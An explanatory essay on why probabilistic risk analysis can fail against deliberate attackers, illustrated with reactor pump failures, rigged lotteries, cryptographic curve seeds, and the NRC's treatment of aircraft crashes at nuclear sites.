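# Adversarial influence on apparently random variables, and why probabilistic risk analysis can fail under attack

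## What does ordinary probabilistic risk analysis assume about chance?

Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will fail and how much harm the failures will do. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and calculate the probability and consequences of each one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) produced its first PRAs in the 1970s. NASA relied on the method more heavily after the 1986 Challenger disaster, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear weapons and waste repositories.

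Ordinary probabilistic risk analysis deals with accidents, meaning failures that nobody is trying to cause. Analysts treat some quantities as chance, such as whether a pump starts or which way the wind is blowing. An attacker, who is trying to cause the failure, may be able to set, bias, time or retry some of these quantities, and then the calculated probability no longer describes the risk. Other quantities stay out of the attacker's reach. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how analysts arrive at the probability.

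### From a broken pipe to a frequency

The NRC's training course for reactor inspectors, *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016), bases probabilistic risk analysis on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

Analysts begin with initiating events, which are the first events in accident sequences, such as a pipe break or a loss of power from outside the plant. They give each one a frequency in events per year. In one exercise from the course, a plant had seven unplanned disturbances in ten years and was running for 85% of that time, or 8.5 years, so the frequency is about 0.8 per operating year. For events too rare to have happened at any one plant, analysts use industry-wide records, and for the rarest events they build physical models.

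The analyst next draws an event tree. It assumes that the initiating event has happened and traces, roughly in order of time, whether each safety function works, with one branch for success and another for failure. The course's tree for a medium-sized break in the cooling pipes covers whether the reactor shuts down, whether high-pressure pumps inject water, whether the containment building gets cooling, and whether the pumps can later recirculate the water. The tree has five paths, and the core stays undamaged only on the path where everything works.

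Every branch needs a probability, which the analyst usually gets from a fault tree. The analyst starts with the failure of a whole system and works down through the failures that could cause it, until reaching components with available failure data. The result is a list of cut sets, which are combinations of component failures that together cause the system to fail.

One of the course's worked examples is a system that injects emergency coolant. It has one tank, one manual valve, two pumps that each feed through their own check valve, and three motor-operated valves, any one of which is enough. The system has seven minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that disable it but would not if any one failure were removed. Examples are losing the tank, losing both pumps, and losing all three motor-operated valves. With the course's figures, including a failure probability of 0.01 for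 each pump, the probabilities of the seven sets add up to 0.000153. Losing both pumps accounts for 0.0001 of that, about two thirds.

For each path of the event tree, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that follow. The analyst then adds the frequencies of all the sequences with the same outcome to get the frequency of that outcome, as the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a background paper for the public, explains. For reactors, the outcome studied is usually core damage, and the NRC's goal is less than one such event per plant in 10,000 years. According to the course, a hundred plants exactly at that limit for forty years would have about a one in three chance of at least one core-damage accident among them.

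### Two pumps

A reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Each pump fails on demand with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Real pumps share things. They may come from the same factory, corrode in the same damp room, or go back together wrongly after the same technician's visit. Analysts speak of a common-cause failure when one shared cause makes several components fail, and the oldest way of modelling it, the beta-factor model, needs a single extra number: the fraction β of each component's failures that comes from a shared cause. Suppose β is a tenth. Then 0.001 of each pump's 0.01 is shared and takes out both pumps together, while the remaining 0.009 is independent. The probability of losing both is

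0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or about 0.0011. Nine tenths of the failures are still independent, and the answer has gone up elevenfold.

The value of β can be higher than a tenth. The NRC course works through an example with 47 failures of motor-driven pumps in about 15,667 demands. Common causes produced ten of those failures, so β is about 0.21. Multiplying the independent probabilities gives a 0.000009 probability of losing both pumps. Adding the common causes raises it to 0.00064, about seventy times as high.

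Suppose a severe storm forces the plant to rely on these pumps once every 200 years on average, or 0.005 times a year.

| | Independent pumps | A tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pumps fail on demand | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Accidents per year | 0.0000005 | 0.0000054 |
| Average time between accidents | 2 million years | about 185,000 years |

This difference can determine whether the storm stays in the safety analysis. Analysts cannot follow every conceivable sequence, so they leave out events whose probability falls below a screening threshold. Under the course's thresholds for external hazards at plants that do not meet the NRC's 1975 design criteria, analysts can drop a hazard if it occurs less than once in 100,000 years, or if a deliberately pessimistic estimate puts the resulting core damage below once in a million years. The storm can be dropped under the core-damage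 threshold if the pumps fail independently, but it exceeds that threshold by a factor of about five if they share a cause of failure.

### What has to be true for the arithmetic to work

Four assumptions stand behind these calculations.

1. The distribution is stable. A pump that fails once in a hundred demands this year will do so next year.
2. Failures do not depend on one another, or the analyst has modelled the way they do.
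3. The hazard does not respond to the defence or to the analysis.
4. Past frequencies inform future ones.

Practitioners know that some of these assumptions don't always hold, and they have ways to compensate. On stability, the NRC course warns inspectors that the generic figure for loss of outside power, 0.05 a year, may be wrong for a plant in "tornado alley", and even less accurate at the height of the tornado season. When a plant has few records, analysts can use Bayesian updating, which starts from an industry-wide estimate and adjusts it as the plant's own data come in. This gives a usable estimate even when a component has never failed in fifty demands.

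Analysts model dependent failures with the beta factor and its successors, though the course describes their limits. Analysts do not usually apply these models across different systems, or between unlike components such as a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven one. The models are also statistical, using records of how often components have failed together without modeling what caused them to.

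Ordinary probabilistic risk analysis has no correction for hazards that respond to defences, because accidents don't require one. If a plant's owner adds a third pump, the calculated risk and the real risk both fall, since the extra pump doesn't make cooling pipes break more often or in a different place. Similarly, letting someone read the list of cut sets, the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, doesn't make an earthquake more likely to produce the one at the top.

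PRA includes people, but treats them as components that can fail. Human reliability analysis assigns operators an error probability and adjusts it for their circumstances. The method the NRC uses multiplies that probability by ten when operators have barely enough time and divides it by ten when they have plenty of extra time. Analysts normally model forgotten steps and the simplest slips, so such a model leaves out an operator who wants the core to melt.

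This omission is deliberate. The course's initial list of external hazards includes sabotage and war, along with avalanches and meteorites. But the industry's rulebook, the American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), covers hazards inside and outside the plant and explicitly excludes only purposeful human threats, such as sabotage and terrorism. A core-damage frequency calculated under that standard is therefore a frequency of accidents and not a measure of the whole risk.

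### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts sort uncertainty into two kinds, but this division doesn't separate what an attacker can affect from what an attacker can't.

Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is the variability of a process. Light bulbs with a rated life of 1,000 hours do not all burn out at the thousandth hour, and knowing the average exactly would not help you predict when the next one will fail. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is the analyst's ignorance, for instance about what the average is. It can be very large. For a large break in a reactor's cooling pipes, the NRC course gives estimates of once in 2,000 years, from a study of the North Anna plant in Virginia, and once in 400,000 years, from a compilation of industry averages.

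Analysts combine the two kinds in layers. For example, they model the number of pipe breaks in a year as a random process with some rate, and use a second probability distribution to represent their doubt about that rate. A computer draws many values from the second distribution and recalculates the result for each one, which gives a spread of answers instead of one.

The boundary between the kinds is blurry even without an attacker. Whether an emergency diesel generator starts the next time the plant needs it depends on the wear of its parts and the conditions at that moment. Someone with complete knowledge of both would not need a probability. According to the course, analysts have to treat the start as random because they lack that knowledge.

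Both aleatory and epistemic quantities include some unaffected variables, whose distributions are the same whatever an attacker does, and some manipulable variables, which the attacker can change. Among the aleatory quantities, no attacker can change the timing of earthquakes, but somebody with access to the diesel engine could make sure that it fails to start. Among the epistemic ones, nobody can alter how strong an earthquake the rock under the site can produce, but a saboteur at the supplier might have put a hidden defect in a batch of valves.

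A wider error band does not solve this problem, because the band expresses doubt about a rate that is assumed to exist already and to stay fixed. If someone can change the rate after the analysis, the true value may lie far outside the band, and collecting more accident data would only narrow the band around the wrong number.

### Two devils

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used two devils to distinguish a natural hazard from an opponent. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) wrote that the scientist plays a game against disorder, and that the right tactics depend on which devil is behind it. He named one after Augustine, who held that evil is only an absence of good. The Augustinian devil is "the measure of our own weakness". We may need all our resources to work out its policy, but the policy stays the same once we have done so. He named the other after the Manichaeans,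 who believed in an independent power of evil. The Manichaean devil bluffs like a poker player, keeps its policy secret, and switches to another policy when we begin to see through it.

Wiener concluded that a physicist can take his time, because nature will not discover the experimental method and change in response. The physicist's best moments therefore decide the outcome, whereas a chess player's worst moments do, because an alert adversary will punish a single mistake. Wiener thought the scientist's habit of mind was right for science but made scientists easy to dupe in war and politics. In these terms, PRA is a set of tools for the Augustinian devil, because it assumes that the hazard does not respond.

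Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish who is who. Serious errors survived in published protocols for years, including one that remained for seventeen years in a protocol of Needham's own, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages and looks as if care would be enough to get it right. They attributed this to an opponent who controls the network and can alter messages at will, so that the programmer is in effect working with a computer that gives the most harmful wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrasted this with programming "Murphy's" computer, the everyday job, where whatever can go wrong sooner or later does, but without malice. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that secure software has to survive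 someone who keeps trying to make it fail, whereas reliable software has to survive random faults.

One of their cases shows how much the two tests can differ. A large British bank let its cash machines check a customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card, but nothing tied that PIN to the account number. Thieves drew on other people's accounts with a PIN of their own, and the method worked every time. Random damage to a card's magnetic strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another, so years of ordinary wear could have passed without exposing the flaw.

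Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a route to failure that accidents take once in a million times may be fully exploitable by an attacker who controls it. They are writing about AI systems, but the reasoning is general. Accidental faults stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so a large enough dataset gives decent probabilities, apart from the occasional surprise. Attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point, so past frequencies are a poor guide and security engineers tend to plan for the worst case. Reactor engineers sometimes do the same because they cannot predict the weather during an accident. Some of their siting calculations assume that the wind always blows towards the largest population centre.

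The one-in-a-million figure is illustrative, and it assumes that the attacker controls the route. Many cases don't meet that condition. For example, Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which ordinary users provoke an AI system out of curiosity or for fun, with no plan to break it. In the pump example, an attacker who could trigger the shared cause at will would raise the probability of losing both pumps from 0.00108 to 1. But the plant would still need those pumps only during the storm, which comes once in 200 years, unless the attacker had another way to make the plant depend on them.

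## Which uncertain quantities can an attacker influence, and how?

In the two-pump example, an attacker could make the pumps fail but could not cause the storm that makes the plant need them. We need a definition to decide which other quantities an attacker can influence.

Take an uncertain quantity X and list every action open to the attacker, including doing nothing. X is an unaffected variable if its distribution is the same under every action on the list:

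P(X ≤ x | the attacker does a) = P(X ≤ x | the attacker does nothing), for every action a and every value x.

If at least one action changes the distribution, X is a manipulable variable.

The formula compares what would happen if the attacker acted in different ways, which is not the same as comparing days with attacks to days without them. If arsonists wait for dry, windy weather, fire records will show more arson on windy days, even though the arsonists have no effect on the wind.

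Analysts have to apply the test to variables together as well as one at a time. Suppose a saboteur can't make either of two pumps fail more often than its usual once in a hundred demands, but can make both fail on the same occasions. Each pump's failure rate stays the same, but the probability of losing both rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

### Access and technique

The definition depends on a list of actions, so it also depends on who the attacker is. Whether the emergency diesel generator starts is manipulable for the technician who services it but unaffected for a stranger outside the fence. An analyst who calls a variable unaffected should therefore specify the attacker, such as someone with an internet connection, an employee or a supplier.

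The list of quantities an attacker can influence also grows as techniques improve. For decades, bit flips in computer memory were accidents caused by stray radiation or worn chips. In 2014, researchers showed that they could use a program to cause such flips deliberately. Defenders can shorten the list, for instance by taking back a contractor's keys.

Attackers can exploit an uncertain quantity in six main ways. They can set its value, bias the process that generates it, predict it, choose when to act, choose a target, or try repeatedly. The first two change the quantity's distribution, and a quantity is manipulable if an attacker can do either. The other four also work on quantities whose distribution never changes.

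### Setting a value and biasing a generator

Many programs store data in hash tables. A formula turns each item's name, or key, into a bin number, and the program looks for the item only in that bin. Ordinary keys spread out fairly evenly, so each bin holds few items and searches are fast. Programmers relied on this average behavior for years.

A hash table uses a formula to assign keys to bins. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, showed that an attacker who knows the formula can choose keys that all land in the same bin, so the program has to compare each new key with all the earlier ones. For 10,000 keys, that takes about 50 million comparisons, compared with something like 10,000 for ordinary data. The lower figure is based on the average for ordinary keys, which doesn't apply when an attacker chooses them. Crosby and Wallach tried the attack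 on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. They sent it less data than a dial-up modem could carry, and after six minutes it was missing up to 71% of the traffic.

Eddie Tipton wrote the software that drew the numbers for several US state lotteries, and he hid extra instructions in it. On three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening, the program replaced its normal source of randomness with one Tipton could largely predict. This narrowed the likely combinations from several million to a few hundred. He and his associates bought tickets for those draws in several states between 2005 and 2011, and he pleaded guilty in 2017. The draws were fair on all other days, so a statistical test of a typical month's results would not have revealed the tampering.

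### Predicting a value

Secret keys protect data only if nobody can guess them. In 2006, a volunteer who maintained encryption software for Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code that a checking tool had flagged. This removed almost everything that made new keys unpredictable, except a number that the computer assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could then list every key the software would ever produce for a given key type, key size and kind of machine, even though no attacker had tampered with the process that made the keys. Each key still looked random on its own, and nobody noticed the flaw until May 2008.

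Accidents like the Debian flaw recur. In 2012, according to *Biased Nonce Sense*, a paper on flawed digital signatures, Heninger and three colleagues compromised the keys of 1% of the hosts using SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, by looking for random numbers that devices had used twice. They traced the problem mainly to poor random number generation on small, cheap devices. In 2026 a vulnerability notice, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign*, described a code library that drew its secret numbers from a predictable source. An attacker could recover a private key and forge signatures for as long as the key stayed in use.

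Better mathematics can make a value easier to recover even when the generator works properly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the HAWK attack halved the scheme's effective key strength after 60 hours of work, and the AES attack ran 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Neither attack affected systems in use, but an analyst relying on the old figures for HAWK would have had to revise them within days.

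### Choosing the time

Someone who sees which side of a coin faces up before a toss can predict the result slightly better than chance. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "random numbers"*, a page of his blog, quotes a study of the slight tendency of tossed coins to land the same way up as they started. A gambler who knows the starting side and bets a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses wins $19 on average, which means being right about 50.95% of the time. That edge is bigger than a casino's against a perfect blackjack player, and the gambler gets it without touching the coin. The researchers advise hiding the starting side when a toss decides something important.

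An attacker who can wait does much better. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who checks each day how likely an attack is to succeed and strikes only if the chance is at least a threshold p. Suppose that each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of other days, and that the attacker reads it correctly.

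Suppose an attack's chance of success is drawn independently each day, uniformly between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time. One day in ten is that good, so the average wait is ten days, counting the day of the attack. For any threshold p, the success rate is (1 + p)/2 and the average wait is 1/(1 − p) days.

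| Lowest chance the attacker accepts | Success rate | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 50% | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 days |
| 0.9 | 95% | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 100 days |

The daily chance has the same distribution in every row. A defender who measured it for a year would correctly report an average of one half but would badly misjudge the attack's chance of success. Brown and Cox use this point to criticize a common formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. The probability of success has no definite value until the analyst knows how patient the attacker is.

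Waiting helps less when the attacker's readings are unreliable or when guards may catch the attacker first. If the reading is right on half the days and worthless on the rest, waiting for a reading of at least 0.9 succeeds about 73% of the time. If the readings are accurate but guards have a 5% chance of catching the attacker after each day spent waiting, the same threshold succeeds only about 66% of the time. The best threshold is then about 0.72, which succeeds about 76% of the time. Guards who look for people lying in wait therefore reduce the risk, even if they don't make the target less vulnerable on any given day.

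### Choosing the target

Accidents happen more or less at random across a system. Suppose an electricity grid has 1,000 equally reliable substations, and five of them are so critical that losing any one would black out the whole region. A random breakdown has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting one of those five, but an attacker who knows which they are can target one of them directly.

Attackers can also investigate before they commit themselves. In an example from Brown and Cox, everyone knows that attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and the attacker can afford only one of them. With nothing more to go on, the attacker picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. In the 60% of cases where it will, the attacker goes ahead. In the other 40% the attacker switches to A, which works 30% of the time. The overall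 chance of success is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

Neither target has become weaker, but a defender who was certain the attacker would choose B, because it looked like the better target, will be wrong four times in ten.

Attackers who wait and attackers who investigate both gain by learning something before they choose. Let s(a, X) be the chance that action a succeeds when the uncertain quantity has the value X. An attacker who must choose before learning X has at most a max E[s(a, X)] chance of success, where the maximum is over actions. If the attacker sees X first, this rises to E[max s(a, X)], or stays the same if seeing X would give the attacker no reason to change actions.

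### Trying again

A thief with a stolen bank card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one try. If the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance is 3 in 10,000. Without that limit, the thief is certain to guess it eventually. The PIN is equally random in both cases, so the added protection comes from the limit on guesses.

Retrying is harder to spot when the attacker makes the attempts in private and publishes only the one that worked, because the result looks like a single random draw.

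### Was this number chosen?

Analysts sometimes have to judge whether someone deliberately chose a number that is already in use and looks random. The number alone may not help, because someone can try a billion candidates and keep the last, which can look just as random as the first. Cryptographers argued for a quarter of a century about whether a set of constants from the US government had been deliberately chosen.

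Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the traffic on the web. Its users share a public curve, an equation with fixed coefficients, and rely on a calculation that is easy to do on that curve but infeasible to reverse. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves, each with a 160-bit number called a seed. Hashing the seed, which scrambles it in a fixed but unpredictable way, gives the value that determines one of the coefficients. Anyone could check that a curve matched its seed. But the seeds had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the agency did not explain them.

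The hash prevents a curve's designer from choosing a coefficient directly, but the designer can still try one seed after another. If a secret weakness affects a fraction ε of acceptable curves, choosing among N of them raises the chance of getting a weak one from ε to 1 − (1 − ε)^N, as *Failures in NIST's ECC Standards* (2016) points out. If one acceptable curve in a million is weak, trying three million gives the designer a 95% chance of finding a weak one.

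*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports that in the early 1990s supporters of a rival system accused the NSA of putting a back door into a signature standard, but produced no evidence. The NSA did later put a back door into a random number generator called Dual EC, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes. Whoever created the generator's constants could know a secret number relating them and use it to predict the output.

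Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) worked out what it would take to rig a curve in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a paper written as mock advice to a saboteur. They also made curves with a coefficient containing a string they had chosen in advance, BADA55. For one group of curves, they generated seeds until the coefficient began with that string. About one coefficient in 17 million starts with those six hexadecimal digits by chance. The finished curves passed the standard security tests and were "verifiably random" in the same sense as NIST's. SafeCurves' *BADA55 elliptic curves*, a web page about the project, calls that phrase deceptive because people can verify only that someone computed a hash correctly. The string is harmless, but an attacker could use a similar search to select a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness.

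Bernstein and colleagues found that a designer still has a great deal of choice when deriving seeds from familiar constants such as π, although the method seems to leave none. Brainpool's designers used this method in their 2005 standard, after criticising NIST's seeds as unexplained. Cryptographers had accepted sines, square roots, cube roots, e and 1/π without complaint, so one of the BADA55 curves uses the cosine of 1. Different constants, combined with other plausible variations on Brainpool's procedure, gave millions of possible curves. Variations on a stricter procedure from Microsoft gave hundreds of thousands. None of this was evidence that anyone had rigged a curve, and Bernstein and colleagues explicitly declined to judge which real standards had been sabotaged.

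The best account of NIST's seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician said to have made them. He remembered hashing a joke sentence along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise", but his computer had been replaced and he could never find the exact words. He died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the missing sentences, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda said he did not believe there was a back door but wanted to end the doubts.

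In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the seeds had not come from a sentence. An employee had asked an internal Claude model to find their origin, without giving it any hints, and it took less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model set aside the story about the joke and tested 34 variants of random number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of one generator that came with the C programming language. The model then ran that generator backwards to recover its starting values, which were ten clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

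Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started on August 16, 1997. The match could not plausibly be a coincidence, because a 32-bit clock time and a position among the first 8,000 or so candidates can produce at most about 2^45 of the 2^160 possible seeds.

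The discovery also limits how much choice the NSA could have had. Valsorda supposes that the agency could have used any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds. That makes about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed proposal for how the agency might have rigged the curves, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, needed 70 bits.

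An attacker with a billion options could still find a weakness that affects one curve in a billion. Valsorda credits Koblitz and Menezes with the argument that 25 years of public research would probably have uncovered any weakness common enough for the NSA to exploit. That argument complements the billion-option limit, which addresses weaknesses too rare to find with that many options.

The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others were skipped. Infobae reports that Anthropic also could not account for the seed of one lesser-used curve or the published base points of four of the main curves.

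The seeds were probably chosen honestly, but doubts about them still caused trouble. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writing for the nonprofit that received the tripled prize, says such doubts erode trust in the infrastructure. Documenting the procedure in 1997 would have prevented most of them.

### Questions to ask of a variable

An analyst can put the same questions to any uncertain quantity in a model:

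1. Who could change it? The answer should cover outsiders, employees and suppliers separately, and include changes that only make several failures coincide.
2. Who could predict it? If a computer or a person generated the value, the analyst needs to know how, because a predictable value can pass every statistical test.
3. Could an attacker see it before acting, and how often does it change? Nobody can alter the wind, but anyone can look at a forecast and wait for a better day. Waiting for the storm in the pump example would take 200 years on average.
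4. Does the model average over times or places that an attacker could choose between? If so, the best case for the attacker matters more than the average.
5. How many attempts does an attacker get, and what does a failed one cost?
6. If somebody supplied the value, how many others could they have supplied without anyone objecting?
7. What new access or technique would change these answers, and who would notice if it arrived?

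## What happened when nuclear regulators treated aircraft crashes as random?

A plane may hit a nuclear site by accident or because its pilot means it to. The damage could be the same, but accident statistics cover only the first case. The NRC's staff and judges calculated the probability of accidental crashes in detail, while its commissioners decided that nobody could calculate the probability of a deliberate one.

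### The spent fuel pool

Used reactor fuel stays hot for years, so plants keep it under water in concrete pools. If a pool drained and nobody could refill it, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. NRC staff estimated how often this might happen at permanently closed plants, considering aircraft crashes among other causes. They put the mean frequency of catastrophic pool damage from a crash at 2.9 in a billion per year, or about once in 345 million years.

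The NRC's *Structural Integrity of Spent Fuel Pool Structures Subject to Aircraft Crashes*, the appendix with the calculation, is dated October 2000, eleven months before hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

The staff started with accident data from the US Department of Energy for five types of aircraft. The average rates add up to about 0.000206 crashes per square mile per year, or about one crash per square mile every 4,900 years. General aviation, which is mostly private planes, accounts for 97% of that rate and airliners for 0.2%. The pool measures 100 by 50 feet, or about 0.00018 square miles, so the rate of direct hits is 3.7 in 100 million per year.

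Most of those hits would not drain the pool. The staff assumed that half of the aircraft are large enough to get through six feet of reinforced concrete, that a large one does so with probability 0.32, and that half of the resulting crashes uncover the fuel. The whole product is

0.000206 × 0.00018 × 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000000003 per year,

which is the staff's 2.9 in a billion, apart from rounding. Most of these factors are averages over accidents, and a deliberate pilot could change them.

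| Factor | Staff's value | What a deliberate pilot could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per square mile per year | 0.000206 | Whether and where the plane crashes |
| Area of the pool, in square miles | 0.00018 | Not the area, but aiming replaces the luck of landing on it |
| Share of aircraft that are large | 0.5 | The choice of aircraft |
| Chance that a large aircraft gets through the concrete | 0.32 | Speed and angle, within limits |
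| Chance that the damage uncovers the fuel | 0.5 | The point of impact, within limits |

The thickness of the concrete matters in both cases, but it is an unaffected variable because no pilot can alter it. For a five-foot wall, the staff used 0.45 instead of 0.32, and the result rose to 4.1 in a billion.

If a pilot deliberately hits the pool with a large aircraft, the first three factors no longer apply. The other two give 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, even if the pilot has no control over speed, angle or point of impact. This is a probability per attack, so converting it to a yearly risk requires the frequency of attacks on that pool, which the staff did not estimate. But dividing the yearly accident risk of 2.9 in a billion by 0.16 shows that deliberate crashes would account for most of the risk if a given pool were attacked more than about once in 55 million years. If the pilot hits the pool only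 one time in ten, the threshold is one attack in 5.5 million years.

The staff gave a range around their estimate, from about 0.01 to 43 in a billion. The top is some 4,500 times the bottom, but the range comes entirely from using the lowest and highest accident rates in the Department of Energy's data, so it doesn't include any uncertainty about attacks.

They made a similar assumption about the power supplies and cooling equipment that a pool depends on. In one version of the calculation, a crash on a large building had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the critical equipment inside, which is roughly that equipment's share of the floor area. That estimate is reasonable if an aircraft is equally likely to hit any part of the building.

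The staff concluded that aircraft mattered less than other causes of pool failure. That may well be right for accidents, and their assumption that half the aircraft are large looks pessimistic because private planes account for most of the crash rate. Their estimate is misleading only if someone reads it as the risk from all aircraft crashes, including deliberate ones.

### F-16s over Skull Valley

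A few years later, a calculation of the same kind determined whether a storage site met the NRC's safety standard. Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of nuclear utilities, wanted to keep up to 4,000 casks of spent fuel on a Goshute reservation in Skull Valley, Utah, 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. F-16 fighter jets flew down the valley about 7,000 times a year on their way to a training range. The state, which opposed the site, argued that a jet might crash into the casks.

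The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of NRC administrative judges, explained in *Private Fuel Storage, LLC* (2005) that a site has to withstand any accident likely enough to count as "credible". The threshold here was a one-in-a-million chance per year of a crash that released too much radiation. In 2003 the Board had found that the probability of an F-16 hitting the site was over four in a million, so the consortium had to address the consequences of a crash.

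It once proposed to start with only 336 casks, which would make the site a smaller target, but dropped the idea after the Board rejected it on procedural grounds. A smaller site reduces the chance of an accidental hit, because that chance depends on area. It helps much less against a pilot aiming at the casks, although there would be less fuel to release.

The consortium's main argument was that the casks were strong. Each consisted of a sealed steel canister inside a thick shell of concrete and steel. After a closed hearing that lasted 16 days, two of the three judges accepted that an F-16 would not damage a canister if it hit at or below a certain speed and angle, which they called the "bounding impact". They also accepted that over 80% of accidental crashes into the site would be milder than that. If we take the crash probability as exactly four in a million and the dangerous share as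 exactly a fifth, the result is

4 in a million × 0.2 = 0.8 in a million,

just under the threshold. Had only 70% of crashes been mild enough, the answer would have been 1.2 in a million and the argument would have failed. Judge Peter Lam dissented.

The argument assumes that speed and angle are random. The judges based their 80% on the nature of the flights down the valley and on reports of earlier F-16 crashes around the world in similar circumstances. It is an estimate of how often accidents fall outside the failure set, the conditions under which the system fails. Here those conditions are the combinations of speed and angle that would breach a canister. A pilot who wanted to breach one would try to reach those conditions. Success would then depend on whether the plane could reach them and how well the pilot could fly it, not on how often past accidents had reached them.

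The majority acknowledged that the site passed only marginally, and pointed to four considerations, left out of the calculation, that made them more comfortable:

1. A crash might be off-center and do less damage than a direct hit.
2. A plane that came down short and skidded into the casks would lose some of its force on the way.
3. A pilot about to eject might first steer away from the site.
4. Further analysis might show that the casks could survive a somewhat harder impact.

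The first three are reassuring only if nobody wants to hit the casks. A hostile pilot would steer towards the site and try to avoid a glancing blow or a skid. The fourth is about the casks themselves, so it would help whether the crash was accidental or deliberate.

The Board kept the bounding speed and angle secret because they could interest terrorists. This precaution makes sense only if someone might be able to choose the speed and angle, since secrecy has no effect on accidents. The Board was still consistent, because the question before it was about accidental crashes, and the NRC's commissioners had already refused to have deliberate ones studied in the site's environmental review.

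### An attack without a probability

Within months of September 11, Utah had asked for an analysis of terrorists flying a fully loaded jumbo jet into the site. It made the request under the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear safety, and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions in advance. The Board rejected the Atomic Energy Act claim because in 1998 the NRC had considered requiring such sites to protect against hostile aircraft and had decided not to. Utah later dropped that claim and pursued the NEPA claim. It wanted the NRC to assume an attack and examine the consequences, rather than predict how likely an attack was.

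The commissioners refused in December 2002, in order CLI-02-25. They described the attack as a catastrophe whose likelihood was "impossible to quantify". They wrote that risk is generally probability times consequences, and that they had no meaningful way to calculate the probability. They saw earthquakes and severe storms as different because geological and weather records for the area make those events reasonably predictable.

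They had three other reasons, and they held in the full order, the NRC's *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), that each of the four was enough by itself.

The commissioners first argued that a terrorist attack was not a natural or expected result of licensing the site, and that the threat existed independently of it. They worried that a duty to study such attacks would have no limit and would extend to every federal decision about a highway, dam or bridge.

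They also thought that Utah was asking for a worst-case analysis, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that NEPA does not require one. Agencies that had to do such analyses could always think of something worse, and the results might alarm the public about events that were only theoretically possible.

Their remaining reason was secrecy. NEPA reviews are public, and a useful review of terrorism would have to describe a site's vulnerabilities and how its operators protected it. The law also forbids the NRC from releasing key security information.

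The commissioners stressed that they were addressing terrorism outside the NEPA process. Since September 11, the NRC had issued more than thirty threat advisories and updates. In February 2002 it ordered additional security measures at all 104 licensed power reactors, including more patrols, more guards and stronger barriers. It had also set up an office for nuclear security and begun a major study of how a large airliner crash would affect a nuclear facility or a storage cask. The commissioners thought a NEPA review would only have duplicated this work.

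Some of this reasoning is strong. Accident records cannot supply the probability of an attack, and the commissioners did not claim that they could. They could have multiplied the accident rate for airliners by the area of the site and reported a tiny number, but that would have estimated the chance of an accidental crash, not an attack. The point about secrecy also has some merit, because an attacker could use a published study of weak points.

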